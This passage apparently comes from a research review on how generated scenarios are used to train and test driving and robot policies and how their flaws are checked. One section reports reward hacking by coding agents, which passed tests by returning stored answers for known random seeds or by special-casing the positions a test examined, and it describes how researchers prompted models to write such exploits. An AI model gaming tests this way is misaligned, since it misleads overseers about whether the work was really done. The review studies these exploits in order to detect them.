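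*PlannerForge* (2026) prevents many of these errors by limiting what its language model does. The model only interprets the user's request and selects the ego vehicle, while ordinary programs supply the map and traffic, so the model can't create an impossible junction or path. A format check then catches missing or unsupported values, but it is unlikely to detect that a user who asked for light traffic got heavy traffic.

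Paths need limits of their own, because a path can look smooth on a map and still be too abrupt for a car. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, test each path in three ways:

- total acceleration of at most 0.8 times gravity, roughly the grip of tyres on dry asphalt
- sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s²
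- sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, of at most 5 m/s³

Suppose a car moves 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane along a smooth curve. Its sideways acceleration peaks at about 1.4 m/s² if the move takes four seconds, and at about 5.5 m/s² if it takes two. Tyres could handle the higher acceleration, but it exceeds the second limit. Real drivers sometimes swerve this hard, so a strict filter would also remove genuine emergencies. Mammen and colleagues therefore compare the share of generated paths that pass with the share of recorded paths that pass. Their generator learned from recordings of German motorways and is not a language model, but the test applies to paths from any source.

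These rules check one part of a scenario at a time, so they can miss a task that is impossible even though every part looks correct. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites for training web agents. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, prices that differed between pages and missing buttons. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning that some short sequence of actions would complete them. The table compares ways of finding and repairing the defects.

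| Method of checking | Feasible tasks | Human success rate | Minutes per website |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One language model | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Majority vote of five model reviews | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
| General-purpose team of models | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 |
| Full method | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

Fixed rules alone made few more tasks feasible, because they repaired links and data formats but not missing steps. The full method combines rules with several specialised model reviewers. It first repairs defects that are severe, affect many pages or cause other defects, and it stops when no critical defect remains and every task has a working solution. The rise in human success is better evidence that the repairs worked than the rise in feasibility, because the method uses feasibility to decide when to stop. Removing only the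 reviewer that looks for infeasible tasks cut the trained agent's success rate from 58.7% to 38.5%.

### Evidence that success is possible

One successful run proves that a scenario is solvable. WEDGE's filter, which keeps houses where the policy succeeds in two or three of five attempts, therefore removes impossible houses. But it also removes solvable houses where the policy always fails, which are the ones a tester most wants to find.

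One way to make sure a scenario can be solved is to start from a problem with a known solution. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) computes the best result first and then generates an environment around the problem. Where the format allows it, a program replays the best solution and checks that the environment gives the expected reward. In an audit of 80 such environments, all passed. This method only works for problems that a program can solve in advance, which excludes most driving and household tasks.

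A stronger solver can attempt each scenario to test whether it is possible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) discarded every computer task that a strong model failed to solve in a fixed number of attempts. This removes impossible tasks, along with some that are merely very hard. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) shows how difficult it is to separate the two. It generated 555 machine-learning research tasks that passed its automatic checks. GPT-5 made up to 256 attempts at each task and never produced a valid solution for 72 of them (13%). Some of these tasks may be broken, but a solver with a 1% chance of success per attempt would also fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time.

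### How AlignADV generates avoidable attacks

Impossible scenarios are a constant problem in traffic because a search for collisions favours cars that nobody could avoid. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AlignADV. Like the same group's LLM-attacker, AlignADV picks a dangerous path for a nearby car from the forecasts of DenseTNT, a trajectory model. AlignADV uses no language model, but the method could filter attacks from any generator.

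Write U(π, θ) again for the expected return of policy π in scenario θ. AlignADV looks for scenarios that solve

minimise U(π, θ), subject to max over π′ of U(π′, θ) ≥ δ

The first part makes the scenario hard for the current policy π. The condition requires that some policy π′ could reach the minimum safe return δ, which rules out unavoidable crashes.

Nobody can try every possible policy, so AlignADV uses a hand-written expert driver instead. For each recorded scene, DenseTNT proposes 32 paths for the attacking car, and the expert drives the scene against each one. AlignADV labels a path avoidable if the expert doesn't collide and completes at least 85% of its route.

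The labels then become training data for DenseTNT. Each training example is a pair of paths from the same scene, one avoidable (a) and one unavoidable (u). If the expert fails on all 32 paths, AlignADV prefers those on which it got noticeably further. A method called direct preference optimisation adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p_new(a)/p_old(a)) − log(p_new(u)/p_old(u)) ] )

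Here p_old is the probability the original model assigns to a path, p_new is the probability the adjusted model assigns to it, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls as the adjusted model makes avoidable paths more likely, and unavoidable paths less likely, than they were under the original model.

After this training, the number of paths that defeated the expert fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The attacks stayed about as dangerous: at their closest point, the cars were on average 0.58 seconds from a collision. The percentages correspond to about 15,360 paths in total, or 32 for each of the study's 480 scenes, so the count probably includes scenes that supplied the training pairs. The original 4% probably also understates the problem, because the system picks the paths most likely to cause a crash.

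### Choosing attacks for the current policy

AlignADV also selects the scenes that the policy practises. Testing the policy in every scene after each update would take too long, so a neural network predicts its chance of success in each one. One of the network's inputs is a "behavioural fingerprint", the steering and acceleration that the policy chooses in 149 standard traffic situations. The network also receives 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scene, the actions the current policy would take at them, and estimates of how well those actions would work. It predicts success or failure correctly 73% of the time. In the tenth of cases where it predicts failure most confidently, it is right 88.5% of the time.

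If p̂ is the predicted chance of success, each scene gets the weight

w = 1 − p̂

and AlignADV samples scenes in proportion to their weights, which it updates every 25,000 training steps. The collection contains the original recordings and up to five attacked versions of each. New attacks become more frequent during the first half of training, until nine episodes in ten create one.

Mei and colleagues call their approach "learnability-guided", but its sampling weight is a failure rate rather than p(1 − p), because it is highest when the policy is certain to fail. Rutherford and colleagues found that ranking by failure rate works well only when there are no impossible scenarios, so AlignADV's sampling depends on its filter.

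The researchers trained policies on 382 recorded scenes and tested them on 98 others. The table gives averages over several training runs. Its last column shows how many training steps a policy needed before its crash rate in normal traffic fell below 16%.

| Training | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.65% | 40.31% | not reached |
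| Unconstrained attacks | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
| Avoidable attacks, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Full AlignADV | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

Compared with unconstrained attacks, the full method lowered the crash rate by about 4 percentage points in both kinds of traffic. The policy also completed more of its route in normal traffic (79.3% compared with 75.7%), so it didn't avoid crashes by staying still.

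Making the attacks avoidable accounted for 1.2 points of the improvement in normal traffic, less than the typical variation between training runs. Most of the rest came from predicting the policy's success. Choosing scenes by a fixed difficulty score or by past results gave crash rates of 14.70% and 14.85%, about the same as choosing them at random.

AlignADV reached the 16% threshold with 40.6% fewer steps than training with unconstrained attacks. In adversarial traffic, where the threshold was 36%, it needed 30.9% fewer steps. These savings depend heavily on the thresholds, which the policy trained with unconstrained attacks only just met near the end of its million steps. They also exclude the preparation, when the expert drives through thousands of attacks and the prediction network learns from earlier policies.

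### What the expert's failure leaves open

The expert can brake, accelerate and follow its lane, but it never swerves to avoid a collision. It brakes if it predicts a crash ahead or from the side, and speeds up if a car is approaching fast from behind and the road ahead is clear. Suppose the car in front stops dead while the next lane is empty. The expert brakes too late and crashes, so AlignADV labels the scene unavoidable, although a driver who changed lanes would have been safe. The generator then learns to produce fewer such scenes, so the policy gets less practice at swerving.

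The expert's success can also be misleading, because the expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will be in the next few moments. It can brake for a car that is still hidden behind a lorry, whereas a policy that relies on what it can see has no reason to brake. Such a scene passes the filter even if no policy with ordinary sensors could reliably avoid the crash.

Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the expert with several more advanced ones. This would reduce the first error, since a scene would count as avoidable if any expert succeeded. Reducing the second would require experts limited to the policy's own observations.

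### Success checks that grade wrongly

Even in a solvable scenario, the success check may accept a failure or reject a success. Checks written by people have both faults. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, examined 142 tasks from three benchmarks for simulated robots. A language model read each task's instruction and its check's code, and looked for situations where the two might disagree. A program then created these situations in the simulator, and a second model judged the images without seeing the code. They found 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 cases the check accepted an incomplete result, such as when the robot had lifted a bottle but not shaken it, and in the other 21 it rejected a correct one.

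The researchers repaired the faulty checks and graded the same rollouts again to separate errors in the checks from real weaknesses in the policies. Because the robots' behaviour was identical, any change in the verdict came from the check. For one policy, 9.1% of the verdicts changed. In a bell-ringing task, the original check counted it as a success when the gripper stopped above the bell. With the repaired check, one policy kept all its successes, but another's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, revealing a real weakness that the original check had hidden.

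The opposite error makes a policy look weak when it isn't. One policy succeeded in most attempts at moving a stapler onto a mat, but its measured success rate was zero because the check required a precise angle that wasn't in the instruction. Given those results, a system like WEDGE might have generated many more stapler scenes to correct a weakness that didn't exist.

Checks written by language models are even less reliable. In *VerifierBench* (2026), Yin, Chen and colleagues asked 19 models to write success checks for 222 tasks, such as fixing software or handling a bank customer's request, and tested the checks on nearly 5,000 solutions whose correctness they already knew. Depending on the model, the checks accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. The rejection rates are high partly because some checks rejected every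 solution. In the records they analysed, such checks caused at least 88% of the wrong rejections.

In one task, the agent could look up a customer's past disputes, but the model left this action off its list of permitted actions, so the check rejected all nine valid solutions. The models often tested their checks only on solutions that fitted their own mistaken assumptions. In other cases, they submitted a check that had not accepted a correct solution in any test.

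A filter that requires at least one success will remove a solvable task if its check rejects every solution, but it easily lets through tasks whose checks accept wrong solutions. Reusing an existing check, as EnvHarness does, avoids new errors but keeps any that the check already has. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the source material, including 35 in which the grading program counted skipped tests as passes.

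### Agents that pass without solving the task

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found agents that had exploited such faults. One coding agent's developers had trained it on 5,016 recorded attempts that had all passed their tasks' tests. In one attempt, the code checked for the random seeds used in a test and returned answers from a stored table. In another, the code included a special case for the exact position in a nested data structure that the test examined.

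To distinguish these from real solutions, Rajan ran 873 of the attempts and the correct fix on the same inputs. For 19.4% of the attempts, the results differed on a case mentioned in the task description. Some differences were harmless, such as the order of items in a list. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong. A second model agreed on most of these and added others, giving a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the labels.

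Adding tests can close these gaps, but the new tests need checking too. When Rajan asked a language model for tests that would block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the correct solution. A model judging the repairs reported seven tasks as fixed, but only one was. A stricter procedure kept a test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong one failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

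Another approach is to attack each task before training on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* had an agent try to cheat and removed every task where it succeeded. How many exploitable tasks this finds depends on how good the attacker is. Rajan asked two models to write code that passed the tests of 49 software tasks without solving them, and counted a task as vulnerable if the code behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. When the newer model was not shown an excerpt of the correct fix to avoid, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct fix, which it had reached by accident.

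## How generated scenarios change what an agent learns

An agent can learn something false about the world even from a scenario that runs, has a solution and grades success correctly. Selecting scenarios changes how often the agent meets each situation, and an agent that can't tell which situation it is in has to act on the changed frequencies.

### The training objective as a mixture

Let α be the share of training episodes that come from generated scenarios. Training then tries to maximise

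(1 − α) × average return in the target environment + α × average return in the generated scenarios

Whether the second term changes the best policy depends mainly on what the agent can observe. Suppose doors are closed ten times as often in the generated houses as in real ones. The robot can see whether a door is closed, so it can learn to open closed doors and go straight through open ones. That policy is best for any value of α, so the extra closed doors only give the robot more practice.

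Three other conditions must hold. Every situation that occurs in the target environment must still appear in training. The network must have enough capacity and training time to learn all of them, or practice in one will reduce how well it learns another. Finally, rewards in the generated scenarios must match those in the target environment. They don't quite match in DiCode, where Mitsides and colleagues add a bonus that the full game doesn't offer.

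### A hazard the robot can't see

Now suppose the short route to the mug crosses a floor that sometimes has a slippery patch, which the robot's camera can't detect. The short route pays 10 if the floor is clear and −20 if it isn't. A safe detour always pays 5. In real homes the patch is there 10% of the time, so the short route is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

and the robot should take it. A generator that looks for failures will produce far more slippery floors. If half of the generated houses have one, the short route is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 there, and a robot trained only in those houses learns to take the detour. In real homes it then earns 5 instead of 7, a loss of 2 per episode.

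Mixing in real cases reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. The two routes are equally good when the hazard rate is one in six, and in this example the mixture reaches that rate when α is also one in six.

| Share of generated episodes (α) | Hazard rate in training | Value of short route in training | Route learned | Return in real homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 7.0 | short | 7 |
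| 10% | 14% | 5.8 | short | 7 |
| 50% | 30% | 1.0 | detour | 5 |
| 100% | 50% | −5.0 | detour | 5 |

If the robot could see the patch, it would take the short route over clear floors and the detour otherwise, earning 9.5 on average in real homes for any α. An unreliable clue would also help, for example if the floor looked shiny in 80% of slippery cases and 10% of clear ones. With α at 50%, a floor that doesn't look shiny has only about a 9% chance of being slippery, so the robot correctly takes the short route. With generated houses alone, that chance is 18%, so the robot takes the detour even when the floor doesn't look shiny.

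The loss of 2 depends on −20 being the right penalty for a fall. Designers who want a more careful robot may welcome the detour, but they could get it by increasing the penalty, and then they would know how much caution they had specified.

Many driving hazards can't be seen in advance. A parked lorry, for example, looks the same whether or not a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. If a generator puts a pedestrian behind half of all parked lorries, a policy that learns to crawl past every one has learned correctly from its training data.

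### Restoring the real frequencies

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give this problem a formal treatment. Let h be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and P(θ) the real frequency of scenario θ. The value of continuing with policy π is proportional to

Σ P(θ) × P(h | θ) × (return of π from here on in θ), summed over all scenarios θ

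Selecting scenarios replaces P(θ) with a different frequency Q(θ). If h is possible in only one scenario, the sum has a single term, so the replacement doesn't change the best action. If several scenarios could have produced h, the best action can depend on their weights, so it may change. The argument requires Q to include every scenario that occurs in reality.

The simplest correction is to let the generator choose everything except the hidden part. For example, it may pick the floor plan, but a program then adds the slippery patch with its real probability of 10%. This removes the bias but also the extra practice on slippery floors, so the robot may never learn to recover from a skid.

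Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, still trains the agent on selected scenarios but corrects what it learns from them. The agent drives through a selected scenario, which may have a lot of ice. At every step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state and resamples the hidden ice based on how often ice really occurs and what the car has already experienced, so a car that has just skidded several times tends to face more ice than one that hasn't. The second simulator then carries out the agent's action, and the agent learns from the resulting reward and next state, while the original drive continues as before.

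The agent therefore spends plenty of time in the situations that follow a skid and still learns the true probability of hitting another patch of ice. The correction works because a policy can choose its action separately for each history. Visiting some histories more often doesn't change the best action in any of them, as long as the rewards that follow have the right probabilities.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the policy performs within a small margin of the best possible policy, judged by the real frequencies. This holds in the situations that arise in every scenario, including very rare ones. Ordinary training on real frequencies guarantees only that average performance is close to the best, and a rare scenario barely affects the average.

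### Fruit and black ice

Their first experiment isolates the bias. An agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then has to eat either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time, for a reward of 3, and the banana is correct 30% of the time, for a reward of 10. Nothing indicates which is correct, so the agent should always eat the banana, which earns 3.0 on average compared with 2.1 for the apple.

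Robust PLR, the replay method that trains only on stored scenarios with high estimated regret, did worst. Once an agent favours one fruit, regret is highest where the other is correct, so the method kept switching which fruit it rewarded. Random sampling used the right frequencies but didn't introduce the longer layouts gradually, and the agent's average return levelled off at about 1. Agents solved more of the complex layouts when the fruit was drawn at its real frequencies and the rooms were selected by regret. SAMPLR is equivalent to this approach in this task, because the hidden choice affects only the final reward.

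The second experiment used a racing simulator with invisible black ice, where the car cannot brake or accelerate. In the realistic setting, ice covered about 6% of the road on average. The researchers trained agents on simple tracks and tested them on copies of Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Ice on test tracks | Random sampling | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, ice at real frequencies | SAMPLR |
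|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched the simple correction in realistic conditions and did much better on tracks with 40% ice or more. Its agents had practised on ice without becoming too cautious on ordinary roads.

The result for Robust PLR is more surprising. One would expect a method that looks for difficulty to choose too much ice, but it chose less than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues think this happened because returns are larger on clear tracks, which leaves more room for regret there. Selecting scenarios can therefore make an agent too bold as well as too timid, and the direction isn't obvious in advance. (The gap between Robust PLR and random sampling in the realistic mix is only slightly larger than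 its standard error, so the damage in ordinary conditions is clearer from the comparison with the two corrected methods.)

SAMPLR's second simulator was a perfect copy of the first and could compute the exact probability of ice ahead. Few designers will have such a simulator. The method also needs the real frequencies of hazards, and a language model that invents a slippery patch or a pedestrian behind a lorry may not reliably estimate how often these occur. In the two-route example, overestimating the hazard rate at 20% instead of 10% lowers the value of the short route to 4, which is enough to bring back the unnecessary detour. Designers only need to estimate frequencies for things the agent can't see, so they can freely vary visible features such as closed doors and clutter.

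### Separating the goal from a shortcut

Changing how often scenarios appear in training can also correct an agent. In the cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a mixture of the same form as the one above, placing the cheese in the top left corner in a fraction 1 − α of the mazes and elsewhere in the rest. The mouse can see the cheese, so going to it is the right behavior at any value of α. Raising α increases the average reward the mouse loses by always going to the corner, so training is more likely to correct this mistake.

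This suggests searching for the mazes that separate the two goals and showing them to the agent more often. The search doesn't require knowing the wrong goal beforehand, because an agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese isn't in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret comes within ε of the best return in any mix of mazes. A policy that sees the whole maze could in principle have zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and in any average of them.

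The guarantee weakens when the agent can't observe something relevant, such as whether the floor is slippery. Taking the short route has a regret of 25 if the floor is slippery, and taking the detour has a regret of 5 if it is clear. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret takes the detour five times out of six, and earns about 5.3 in real homes instead of 7. Minimizing worst-case regret corrects the mouse's failure but makes this robot too cautious. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a version of their theorem for partly hidden environments, which allows for the regret that no policy can avoid, about 4.2 in this example.

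In their experiments, the mazes came from Robust PLR or from ACCEL, which also edits stored mazes. Each method estimated regret in one of two ways. The practical estimate, a variant of maximum Monte Carlo, uses the agent's best return in the maze so far. The other uses the true best return, which a program computed by solving the maze. With cheese in the corner, agents trained on randomly sampled mazes learned the right goal only when at least about 10% of the mazes separated the goals. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with the true best return worked in all three types of maze at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

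The practical estimate of regret failed in the maze with keys and chests. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, so picking up every key was sensible. A few had ten keys and three chests, so collecting the extra keys wasted time. Because chests were scarce in those few mazes, an agent rarely got a high return there by luck, and the estimated regret stayed low even when the true regret was high. The method therefore steered training away from mazes with high true regret. ACCEL did worse with this estimate than random sampling did, perhaps because its edits produced more of the wrong mazes.

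All the methods that used the practical estimate also failed once the informative mazes became rare enough, since a method can't replay a maze it has never sampled. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn one kind of maze into the other. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could learn the right goal even if the original mix contained no informative mazes.

A language model might be most useful here. Given the information that the cheese is always in the corner, it could suggest moving the cheese instead of relying on a random edit to move it. The study did not test a language model, and its theory assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes. If the success check also counted reaching the corner as success, the agent would keep making the same mistake no matter how many mazes the model wrote.

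### Collisions mixed with recorded traffic

The mazes have an exact dividing line between common and rare scenarios. Driving studies test the mixture less precisely, because generated traffic can differ from real traffic in unintended ways.

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a crash and works backwards. It picks the time, angle and speed at which a new car hits the ego vehicle in a recorded scene, and a traffic model then fills in the car's approach in reverse order. The traffic model predicts movements one at a time, much as a language model predicts words, but it isn't a language model. The method almost always produces a collision, whereas three earlier methods produced one in 47% to 58% of scenes.

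Training paired each of 500 Waymo recordings with one collision version, so α was 50%. Policies trained on this mixture crashed in 11% of unaltered test recordings, compared with 14% for policies trained on recordings only. In test scenes with an added attacker, the rates were 25% and 30%, respectively. The policies trained on the mixture also completed slightly more of their routes in both tests, so they hadn't become safer by standing still. The differences, averaged over eight training runs, are small, and the ranges around the figures touch or overlap. The attackers in the second test also came from the same generator as the ones in training.

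A later study, *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), got the opposite result. It presented a competing method, COSTER, and retrained policies on 1,000 scenes from each of several generators. The study's difficult test used real recordings that a separate scoring method had rated as risky, which is fairer than using any generator's own attackers.

| Training scenes in the retest | Crash rate, ordinary recordings | Crash rate, risky recordings |
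|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 17% | 32% |
| Adv-BMT | 20% | 38% |
| COSTER | 15% | 22% |

Training on Adv-BMT's scenes made the policy worse in both kinds of traffic, most likely because the attackers behaved implausibly. In the retest, 62% of them crossed the edge of the road, compared with 10% of COSTER's. Adv-BMT rejects cars that barely move or turn too sharply, but those rules still allow a car to drive in across a pavement. The crossings happened mainly because Adv-BMT chose the crash at random. When the researchers kept its traffic model but gave it crash positions predicted from real traffic, the share fell to 19%.

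The retest also seems to have trained each policy on one generator's scenes alone, without the equal number of unaltered recordings that Liu and colleagues used. If so, both studies may be right, because the recordings may have limited the harm from the generated scenes. The retest should be read with some caution because it comes from a team with a rival method. COSTER's policy also trained on five variants of each attack, though a version trained on one variant still had a lower crash rate (15%) than a policy trained on unaltered recordings (24%).

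### Synthetic and real data for motion planners

*Generating Traffic Scenarios via In-Context Learning to Learn Better Motion Planner* (Aiersilan, 2024) also shows the value of keeping real data. Aiersilan had GPT-4 turn short descriptions into scripts for the simulator CARLA, recorded how the vehicles and pedestrians moved, and trained existing models on real data, on the simulated data and on both. The models predict where other road users will go, though the paper calls them motion planners. They don't choose actions or learn by reinforcement.

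The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions for one such model, so lower is better. The units may differ between rows.

| Real dataset | Real data only | Simulated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (vehicles on US roads) | 0.88 | 7.98 | 0.84 |
| ETH/UCY (pedestrians) | 1.10 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| VIRAT/ActEV (pedestrians) | 14.11 | 16.05 | 15.32 |

Simulated data alone gave a higher error than real data in every case, and about nine times the error for vehicles. Adding simulated data to real data lowered the error by about 5% for vehicles and 28% in one set of pedestrian scenes, but raised it by 9% in the other. Aiersilan suggests that CARLA simulates vehicles better than pedestrians. This is consistent with the 9% increase but not with the 28% reduction, which was the largest improvement.

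On a fourth dataset, ApolloScape, training on simulated data alone gave better overall results than training on real data. However, there were 17,919 simulated examples and only 94 real ones, and predictions for vehicles became slightly less accurate. The simulated data also came from scripts of selected safe scenes. The gains are therefore evidence that varied simulated traffic can supplement a small dataset, but they don't show much about the effect of training on rare dangers.

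### Forgetting

A policy can also get worse at ordinary situations that it can recognise, because training on other situations has overwritten what it learned. Adaptive training adds to this risk. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that an agent's data already change as its behaviour changes, and that a method that keeps choosing new scenarios adds a second source of change.

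Uni-NaVid's decline after practice on random successes may have been an example. *MindDrive* (2025) reports another, in a driving system built on a language model. The system improved over two rounds of reinforcement learning, but with further rounds its success rate fell from 55% to 45%. The researchers blame forgetting, and say the system had overfitted to its most recent experience. The drop shows that more practice can make an agent worse, but it doesn't show that the choice of scenarios was the cause.

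The usual protection is to keep α well below 1, or to lower it to 0 at the end of training, as EnvGen does by finishing in the original game. VILTA, in which a language model edits the path of a nearby car, gives the most direct evidence on how large α should be. Chen and colleagues found that policies trained with one dangerous scenario for every 2 ordinary ones (an α of 33%) did worse in dangerous traffic than policies trained with one for every 4, 8 or 16. The ratio made no real difference in ordinary traffic, where the policies all completed between 91% and 94% of their routes.

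Chen and colleagues recommend one generated scenario for every eight ordinary ones and conclude that one for every sixteen is too few, but results varied too much between runs to distinguish the three lower proportions. Agents trained with the highest proportion did worst in dangerous traffic. Forgetting how to handle ordinary driving can't explain this, since their results in ordinary traffic barely changed.

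The study's comparison with two rival methods in ordinary traffic was also meant to test for forgetting, but it is an indirect test. A direct test would compare the policy with a copy given the same amount of training, all of it in ordinary traffic.

### Over-caution

Crash rates can't reveal that a policy has become too cautious, because a car that barely moves rarely crashes. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), two policies trained against different attackers had similar crash rates in ordinary recordings, 16% and 18%. But one drove 29% faster and completed 77% of its route instead of 67%. The slower policy had trained with CAT, one of VILTA's two rivals. The paper attributes the difference to protection against forgetting, but excessive caution in the slower policy would explain it equally well.

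VILTA's policy shows a faint sign of the same hesitancy. In ordinary traffic it averaged 21.7 km/h, about 5% slower than the fastest rival, but it also completed more of its routes, so the lower speed may simply have been good driving. Practice with attackers does not always make a policy hesitant. Mei and colleagues found that AlignADV's policies crashed less in ordinary traffic and completed more of their routes.

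*RAD-2* (2026) measures the trade-off most clearly. Its driving system has one network that proposes paths and another that picks among them. The researchers tested it on 512 recorded scenes with a high risk of collision and 512 in which the problem was slow progress. The table shows the results after each added stage of training.

| Training | Collisions in risky scenes | Full distance covered in slow scenes |
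|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| Plus correction of proposed paths from simulated drives | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| Plus further imitation | 40.3% | 52.7% |
| Plus reinforcement learning for the network that picks | 23.4% | 73.6% |

The second stage nearly halved collisions, but the car covered the full distance much less often. Further imitation restored its progress but lost almost half of the safety gain. The last stage improved both safety and progress, so caution and progress don't have to trade off if the system can learn when each is appropriate.

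Changing the scenes had a similar effect to changing the training. Policies that practised only on risky scenes made less progress, those that practised only on slow scenes were less safe, and a mixture gave the best balance. *RAD-2* also discarded scenes in which repeated attempts all earned about the same reward, a filter much like learnability. This filter raised the share of slow scenes completed from 66% to 73% and left the collision rate at 34%. All of these scenes came from recordings, so the results show the effect of selecting scenarios without interference from unrealistic ones.

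The pattern extends to policies that learn only from recorded drives. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025), policies that completed more of their routes in general driving tended to collide more in dangerous scenes. The balance between completing routes and avoiding collisions depended largely on the recorded data. Policies trained on data with more random driving were bolder, while those trained on more uniform data tended to stop.

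None of these studies distinguishes caution caused by seeing hidden hazards too often in training from caution caused by forgetting how to drive normally. A policy that has seen too many pedestrians hidden behind parked lorries should slow down beside lorries and drive normally elsewhere. It would need training in which pedestrians appear there at a realistic rate. A policy that has forgotten ordinary driving would be slow on an empty road too, and more ordinary practice of any kind should help.

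## What the failures found say about a policy's reliability

A generator that changes how often situations occur can mislead both the policy that trains on its scenarios and the people who read the test results. ScenGE's scenarios led to a collision 82% of the time. Few readers would mistake that for the policies' crash rate in ordinary driving, but a less extreme figure would be easier to misread that way.

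### Two failure rates for one policy

Suppose edge cases make up 0.1% of the situations a robot meets in real homes, but half of the scenarios a language model generates. The robot fails in 40% of edge cases and in 0.1% of other situations.

failure rate on generated scenarios = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 20%

failure rate in real homes = 0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.14%

The robot's 20% failure rate on generated scenarios is more than 140 times its 0.14% rate in real homes. The generated scenarios are also a misleading measure of progress. If further training removed every failure in edge cases, the rate on generated scenarios would fall to 0.05%, but the rate in real homes would fall only to 0.10%, because ordinary situations cause about 70% of the real failures. If the same training also raised the failure rate in ordinary situations from 0.1% to 0.15%, the robot would fail slightly more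 often in real homes than before, while the generated scenarios would still show a large improvement.

This calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If the edge cases involve injuries and the ordinary failures involve dropped mugs, the edge cases may deserve most of the attention anyway.

### Correcting for frequency

If testers know how common each scenario is, they can recover the real rate from the generated runs. They give each run a weight:

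w = (frequency of the scenario in real use) / (frequency of the scenario in the test)

Edge cases get a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and other situations get 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate by adding the weights of the failed runs and dividing by the total number of runs. In 1,000 generated runs, the robot fails in about 200 edge cases, which contribute 200 × 0.002 = 0.4. It also fails in an average of 0.5 ordinary situations, which contribute 0.5 × 1.998, or about 1.0. The estimated failure rate is therefore 1.4 in 1,000, or 0.14%.

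The estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any single test. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 ordinary runs fails, in which case the estimate is 0.04%. If one run fails, the estimate rises to 0.24%.

Weighting can also reduce how much information each run provides. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used a failure-predicting network to choose what a policy practises. One policy, trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated four-legged robot, failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so random testing would need about 2,800 runs to find one failure. The researchers chose scenarios from fixed lists, so they could calculate every weight. Even so, in tests of a real robot arm that had learned by imitation, 50 weighted trials provided only about as much information as 12 unweighted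 ones. The estimated failure rate was 3.7% after targeted practice and 8.5% after practice on randomly collected data, but so few effective trials can't establish a difference of that size.

When a language model suggests putting the mug behind a toaster, it doesn't provide either frequency in the formula. Nobody has measured how often real mugs are behind toasters. The frequency in the test is also hard to calculate, because the model could describe the same kitchen in many ways, and later filters that select for difficulty or remove broken scenarios change how often each scenario appears.

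Researchers usually check whether generated scenarios are realistic. *LD-Scene* (2025), which uses a language model to guide traffic generation, measures how dangerous, realistic and varied its scenarios are. *Seeking to Collide* (2025) compares the speeds and accelerations of its generated cars with recorded ones, and reports that the generated cars drive more aggressively but stay within physical limits. Neither check shows how often real drivers behave like the generated ones.

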